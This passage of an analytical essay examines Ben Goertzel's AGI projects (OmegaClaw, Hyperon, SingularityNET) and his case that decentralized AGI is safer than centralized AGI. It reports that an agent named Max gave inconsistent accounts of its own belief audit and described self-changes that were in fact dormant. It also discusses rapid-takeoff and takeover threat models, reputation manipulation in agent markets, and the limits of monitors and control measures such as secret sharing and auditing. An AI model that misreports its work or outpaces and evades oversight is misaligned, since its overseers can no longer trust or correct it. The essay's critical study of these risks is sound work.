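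In a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that for the first time in his career, a system had done far more than he thought he had put into it. He attributed much of this to internet access. He has since proposed linking many groups' OmegaClaw agents into a network he calls a "global brain".

His most detailed example involves an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. With help from several language models, Goertzel wrote a mathematical paper on why intelligent agents should mostly be honest. Max objected that an agent can't repair dishonesty it can't detect, and cited an earlier audit of its own beliefs. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits, which happen whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

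The objection was a good one, but the exchange is weaker evidence of self-modification than Goertzel suggests. He wrote that Max had followed through by changing itself, yet Max reported that its new auditing code was "dormant" and not part of its running loop. Max also gave inconsistent accounts of the audit, first reporting that a colleague's challenge had exposed five of its seven beliefs as inflated, and later crediting the colleague with catching two of seven. Goertzel doesn't compare Max with the same language model using an ordinary file of notes, so we cannot tell how much the Atomspace contributed. He acknowledges that Max makes only light use of Hyperon's reasoning and is not a human-level AGI.

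Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw's gains do not necessarily show up on benchmarks, and pointed out that ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it appeared. But better memory ought to be easy to measure by teaching two agents the same facts and questioning both a week later. OmegaClaw's failures are easier to see, since it sometimes disables itself by rewriting its own code badly. To avoid this, the team now has it try changes on a clone.

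### Do language models need this architecture?

In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues predicted that systems centred on language models would not reach human-level AGI. They thought such models stayed too close to their training data to do work such as scientific research or producing groundbreaking theorems. By 2026 Goertzel was listing four main deficits: poor memory, weak grounding in reality, shallow creativity and an inability to keep learning. He still saw a role for language models as a "knowledge oracle" serving a system centred on something else.

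OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model that September, and some industry leaders said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed the evidence. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not neutral, but it reported Astra's results plainly. The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out the rules and goals without verbal instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another.

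The two scores come from setups that give the model different kinds of memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Goertzel was therefore right that memory can hold a language model back. But OpenAI's remedy did not use a symbolic graph, and the higher score cost $19,000 to obtain, against $26,000 for the lower one. The test doesn't show whether a model can remember a person or a project for months, which is what Goertzel wants from OmegaClaw.

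Astra also had to check its ideas against each environment, which is a form of grounding. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It did less well on practical computer work, scoring 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact symbolic models of the environments, with logical rules and its own shorthand. Goertzel can fairly take this as support for symbolic representations. The finding also suggests that a language model can develop them without a separate symbolic engine.

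His complaint about creativity has held up worst. These models may still fall short in art, but groundbreaking theorems are no longer a good example of what they can't do. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it.

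Goertzel's best remaining point concerns continual learning. Companies train a model and freeze its weights before putting it to use, whereas a brain learns and acts at the same time. A model could score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by learning within each environment and forgetting everything afterwards. Hyperon's symbolic memory only partly solves this problem, because the language model inside OmegaClaw is also frozen. Goertzel hopes to fix that with predictive coding, an alternative to the standard method of training neural networks. He thinks it would let the weights change during a conversation, and that an upgrade of this kind is probably necessary for human-level AGI.

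He also replies more generally that the best systems are no longer just language models, because programmers surround the models with memory stores, code interpreters and proof checkers. He pointed to some 600,000 lines of leaked code from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which he described as "neural-symbolic hackery". This is a reasonable defence of the view that a language model needs other software around it. It is a weaker defence of Hyperon in particular, because an agent can get much of that help from an ordinary code interpreter, without PLN, MOSES or ECAN.

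### From "ten years" to 2029

Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks arguing that human-level AGI was possible in ten years "if we really, really try". Ten years passed without it, and he told Shapira that humanity hadn't tried and that governments and companies became serious only after ChatGPT. The condition makes the forecast hard to score. Most of the money that followed went into language models, so nobody knows what OpenCog would have produced with ten years of good funding.

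He now expects human-level AGI in 2029, though he allows that it could come in 2027 or 2032. The date comes from Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extrapolated the growth of computing power. In 2026 it looks far more plausible than Goertzel's forecasts for Webmind do, and some people think the date is too late. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society replied that neither man had given a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reported that ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI.

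Goertzel himself says that Kurzweil's curve is compatible with scaled-up language models as well as with an integrated design like his, so the arrival of AGI in 2029 would vindicate the curve but not Hyperon.

His view of what happens after AGI has changed more. In 2001 he expected AGI to take a few years to reach superhuman intelligence. He now expects a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months, and thinks it would take that long only if the AGI were cautious about altering itself. He estimates that an AGI could become 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same hardware by rewriting its own software. His view is now much closer to the rapid takeoff that Yudkowsky was urging him to plan for in 2000.

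## SingularityNET and the argument that decentralized AGI is safer

Goertzel continued to work on networked intelligence while he was designing standalone minds. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, a market in which AI agents find, hire and pay one another. It is a form of decentralized AI, which runs on many machines with many owners so that no single party can control or stop it. The market uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, which lets agents trade even when their owners don't know each other.

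Goertzel had wanted a network like this for years. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), he recalls trying to combine global distributed computing with strong encryption in 2001 and 2002 and concluding that the technology wasn't ready. He and a friend also considered using such a network for payments, but decided it would be too slow and expensive for anyone to want.

Goertzel told The Innovator (2017) that agents on SingularityNET would connect in complex networks and "form their own emergent intelligence". Trade connects agents more loosely than any mechanism he had relied on before. Webmind's processes all worked on one memory, whereas agents in a market mostly exchange finished work for money. Few people consider human economies to be minds, even though they coordinate billions of people in this way.

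### One job, from search to rating

SingularityNET's early documentation uses the example of an agent that summarizes documents for companies. Suppose a firm has a folder of reports and photographs.

1. The firm looks for a summarizing agent in a registry on the blockchain. According to the documentation of the platform's contracts, customers can search it by organization, service name or tag.
2. The firm and the agent agree on terms, including a price. The agent signs a description of the service that nobody can alter afterwards, and a second document lists the firm's files and their formats.
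3. The firm puts 100 tokens, the market's currency, into escrow until a set date. If the first summary costs 5 tokens, the firm sends the agent a signed permission to withdraw 5. After a second summary, it signs a new permission for the running total of 10. The agent needs to submit only the latest permission to the blockchain, which saves fees. The firm can reclaim whatever it hasn't spent once the date has passed.
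4. The agent summarizes the text itself but hires a second agent to recognize the people in the photographs, and pays it in the same way.
5. The firm rates the result. Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects, notes that a developer whose ratings fall too low can lose voting rights on the platform.

The ratings are important because an escrow contract can check a signature but not whether a summary is accurate. In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019), SingularityNET researchers proposed weighting each rating by the size of the payment behind it, and used simulations to test when this protects buyers from scams and gives sellers a fair assessment. A scammer would have to make larger payments to give fake ratings more weight, but one who controls both the buyer and seller accounts gets the money back.

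*Anduin* (2026) puts the cost of manipulating a median reputation in active agent marketplaces at $0.0027, or 1/259 of the median volume. *AgentValve* (2026) also reports that manipulation is cheap in a set of agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, where feedback rarely includes evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Both papers studied other markets, but SingularityNET faces the same kind of attack. *Anduin* proposes trusting a new seller only to the extent that payments connect it to sellers the buyer already uses. Fake accounts would gain little under that rule, but honest newcomers may struggle too.

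### What runs and what is planned

The marketplace opened in beta on Ethereum on February 28, 2019, The Sociable reported. In March 2026, developers were still updating the program that connects AI services to the marketplace, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. The program had 52 stars on GitHub, which is few for a central part of a project that old.

The token has attracted more attention. In 2024 SingularityNET merged its token with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, two other projects that combine AI and blockchains, and the three formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. Goertzel joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI." The token had a market value of $541 million when they spoke in mid-2026. That value is weak evidence that agents are hiring each other,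 because traders can buy a token for what they hope the network will become.

ASI Chain is the alliance's blockchain, and its contracts use Hyperon's language, MeTTa. IT Brief UK reported that developers could already use a development version and that wider testing would follow before the chain opened to the public. In mid-2026 Goertzel planned to launch the full chain around the end of the year. Early AGI systems would then run on it, spread over machines with no central owner.

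He was also setting up OpenBGI, short for "open beneficial general intelligence", which is organized as he thinks OpenAI should have been. It has a for-profit and a non-profit part, and he wants the agreements between them to keep the for-profit part from overpowering the non-profit part once AGI arrives. A professional might pay OpenBGI $500 a month for help with research or programming. The system would convert the dollars to tokens, which its agents would use to hire other agents. Goertzel doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes for volunteer programmers, like those who work on Linux, and for spare capacity on people's phones and laptops, much as he once hoped to run Webworld on people's PCs.

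### The quarrel with Yudkowsky

Goertzel argues that decentralization would also make AGI safer, which is one of many things he and Yudkowsky disagree about. In the 2000s he was head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, where, by his account, they debated their differences at length without resolving them. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he accused the institute of sliding from the claim that AGI might kill everyone to the claim that it almost certainly would. He thought delay would also kill people, since AGI could cure diseases, and that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

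In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied in October of that year with much the same argument as in 2010. He agrees that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans, but argues that developers will instead start from some version of human values and build an AI to serve at least some people. He also objects that doom scenarios usually assume a single actor. He thinks an AGI is far less likely to end up with a narrow, destructive goal if thousands or millions of people with different interests contribute to it and govern it.

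Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without relying on a random draw, that developers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. It may have a goal that coincided with good behaviour during training but conflicts with it later. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

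Their argument doesn't depend on a single actor either, because their conclusion applies to any group that builds superintelligence with methods like today's. If nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, having many owners will only produce many AIs with the wrong goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky added that several superintelligences might well cooperate with one another and exclude humanity from their agreement.

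Goertzel also expects the AIs to cooperate. He calls such a group a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky coined for him, meaning something more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind. He conceded to Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent, so the AIs in it have to care about people. Goertzel thinks this is not especially hard to arrange, and compares it to raising children. When Shapira replied that much of a child's compassion may be innate, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is, and said designers must build the equivalent into an AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do.

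Goertzel has an answer to their argument about growing AI. Hyperon's goals would be explicit entries in a system that people designed, so the argument applies to it less directly than to a language model. The argument applies more directly to OmegaClaw, because a language model does much of that agent's thinking and, as of mid-2026, the team had not yet added the goal system. Having many owners protects better against a dictator or a greedy company than against a mistake that all the owners make.

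### Seven conditions

Goertzel made his most detailed case that decentralized AGI is safer in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026). He was replying to Anthropic, which wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead and defensive uses of AI to outpace offensive ones. He asked only how to keep AGI from destroying or egregiously harming humanity, whether or not it shares human values. He thinks the answer depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges".

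| Condition | Question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computing centres that governments can watch? | No. It runs on ordinary, scattered machines, so nobody can enforce a pause. |
| Observability | Can people see what the AI is doing? | Yes. They can read its inferences and search its memory. |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement go gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but changes that people can read are safer at any speed. |
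| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone, for their own ends? | They can copy the code but not the living network. |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, because more participants make it improve faster. |
| Offence and defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent defenders help, but no design makes engineered pathogens easy to handle. |
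| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | Participants share control, within constitutional limits. |

The first answer assumes that Hyperon will work. If the most capable systems still need enormous data centres, the chokepoint is still there and a pause remains possible.

Goertzel admits that the last condition is unsolved. Where votes depend on tokens, the largest holders can take control of the network. NuNet, a sister project, describes SingularityNET as aiming to become a democratically governed cooperative "when matured". According to *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024), SingularityNET was still working on a reputation system to replace simple voting. That would reduce the power of money only if the rich can't buy reputation, and *Anduin* found that reputation could be bought in other markets.

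### What would a copy lose?

Goertzel calls forkability the crux. Anyone can download an ordinary open model, train away its safeguards and run it in private. But he thinks a copy of his network would be much less useful, because the intelligence is "in the network, not in the snapshot".

Suppose a group copies Hyperon's code and the public part of its memory, then disconnects. It keeps the knowledge it copied and the ability to reason with it, but loses later updates, access to the agents it used to hire, and its reputation. Those losses would hurt a business, but a group that wants to make a pathogen has no use for a reputation and doesn't need to keep up with the network in every field. It might not even have to disconnect, since it could keep its dangerous agent private and go on buying harmless-looking services under another name.

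Goertzel admits most of this. He imagines a group whose AGI is only a tenth as intelligent as the global one, but which designs a bioweapon and waits in a bunker while most of humanity dies. Such an attack needs only a temporary lead in one field, so defenders have to be good enough in all of them. He replies that secrecy inside a big company isn't reliable protection either, because spies and reverse engineers get around it. That is reasonable, but it shows only that his network is no worse than the alternative in this case.

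He also concedes that a state could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it. Goertzel's code is open source, he publishes his ideas, and the software runs on ordinary machines, so a government could start with what he has already built. It could set up thousands of nodes and order hospitals, universities and companies to supply data. Its network would probably be less varied than a voluntary one, but it could have far more hardware.

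The argument also compares the network mainly with breakaway copies of it. A company that never joined loses nothing by staying out. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra without SingularityNET, so Goertzel's network would have to catch up with such systems before it had a lead to protect.

In Part 2, Goertzel proposes a technical fix. A reasoning program must repeatedly choose among many possible next steps. Goertzel calls this choice "inference control" and thinks it is the hardest part of making logic work at scale. A network that had reasoned about biology, finance and much else could combine what it learned into better general rules for choosing steps. To stop thieves from copying these rules, he would use secret sharing, which splits information into pieces that are useless until enough of them are combined. The machines holding the pieces would jointly compute the next step and reveal only that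 step. Because the encryption is slow, most reasoning would happen outside it.

Goertzel wants the whole network to be well above the level of ability at which an AI could cause a catastrophe, and anything a thief could extract with a given budget and time to fall below that level. Making the network harder to steal in this way also makes it easier to switch off. Suppose it is split into 100 pieces, each on its own machine, and any 60 are enough to make its most important choices. A thief has to corrupt 60 machines, but disabling 41 stops the network from making those choices. If any 30 pieces are enough, the network survives the loss of 70 machines, but a thief needs to corrupt only 30.

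Goertzel himself lists other gaps. A rival could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation on them. The people authorized to use the system could misuse it. Someone could control enough machines under false names to defeat the protection, and a single carelessly kept log file could expose the rules. The protection is also weak at first because it depends on experience the network has yet to accumulate, so a young network might produce a dangerous AGI before it had much protection.

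### Correcting an AI that improves within months

Goertzel worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and other groups will try to use AGIs for their own ends. He expects a jump in ability within 6 to 12 months of AGI, which would make this period short. An AGI that wasn't cautious about altering itself might make the jump in a week.

If the hundredfold gain in efficiency that Goertzel thinks possible came at a steady rate over a year, the AGI's efficiency would double about every eight weeks. If inspectors spent two months on one version, the AGI would be about twice as efficient by the time they finished. Public inspection and voting are unlikely to keep up, so other AIs would have to do much of the checking, and people would need to be able to trust those AIs.

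Goertzel can't yet show that they could. He told Shapira that he has mathematical arguments that a beneficial superintelligence would probably keep its goals as it modified itself, because it would have the resources to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has no such proof for the period that worries him most, when an AI is barely at the human level and can't model itself and the world well enough.

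The AGI's caution may not last either. Goertzel fears an arms race in which an American AGI and a Chinese AGI each have to upgrade faster than the other. A market puts a milder form of this pressure on its members, because an owner whose agent improves first can win more work.

The secret-sharing scheme might help because the most consequential choices need many machines to take part, and those machines could refuse. Goertzel also wants a broad vote and human review for the most dangerous kinds of task. These measures would restrain AIs inside the network, but by his own argument nobody can enforce a pause outside it. His estimate of 6 to 12 months therefore fits poorly with his safety case, unless the network is far enough ahead to slow down.

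### Readable agents in an unreadable network

Goertzel also relies on transparency, since people can correct only what they can see. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) makes a relevant argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. She expects AI services to connect with each other and with their users and form "megasystems" that may develop goals of their own. Different organizations design the parts, often to compete, so nobody has the authority or means to control the whole. She compares testing each company's product separately to studying a single bird to explain how a flock behaves. Even specialists might be unable to tell where one megasystem ends and another begins, because the same app can belong to several.

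Her evidence that such systems will surprise their makers is modest. It includes an OpenAI hide-and-seek simulation in which teams of AIs learned to stockpile objects, but such a game rewards new tactics. Parts that belong to rivals are difficult to control regardless of this example.

Schneider quotes Goertzel's 1990s essay on the global Web mind as an example of an older, utopian view whose supporters didn't foresee problems such as AI alignment. This is a little unfair to Goertzel, who was discussing at the time whether a global brain might go insane. She doesn't discuss SingularityNET, but the job of summarizing documents shows how her argument would apply to it. The agent that recognizes faces may be a closed neural network, and the market's software only passes requests to it and returns the answers. If the agent that hired it runs on Hyperon, anyone with access can read how that agent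 used the answer, but not how the neural network reached it. Even if each agent were readable, a thousand of them could still do something together that no one expected.

The blockchain would help investigators trace which accounts had paid each other, although the escrow system keeps most individual payments off it. Secret sharing reduces transparency because it is meant to prevent anyone from reading the network's reasoning rules in full. Goertzel plans to give auditors records of who approved a decision and proofs that disclose selected facts about it. Auditors could then check that enough machines had agreed to a step, but not read the rules used to choose it, so the system would be much less transparent than the open mind he describes in Part 1.
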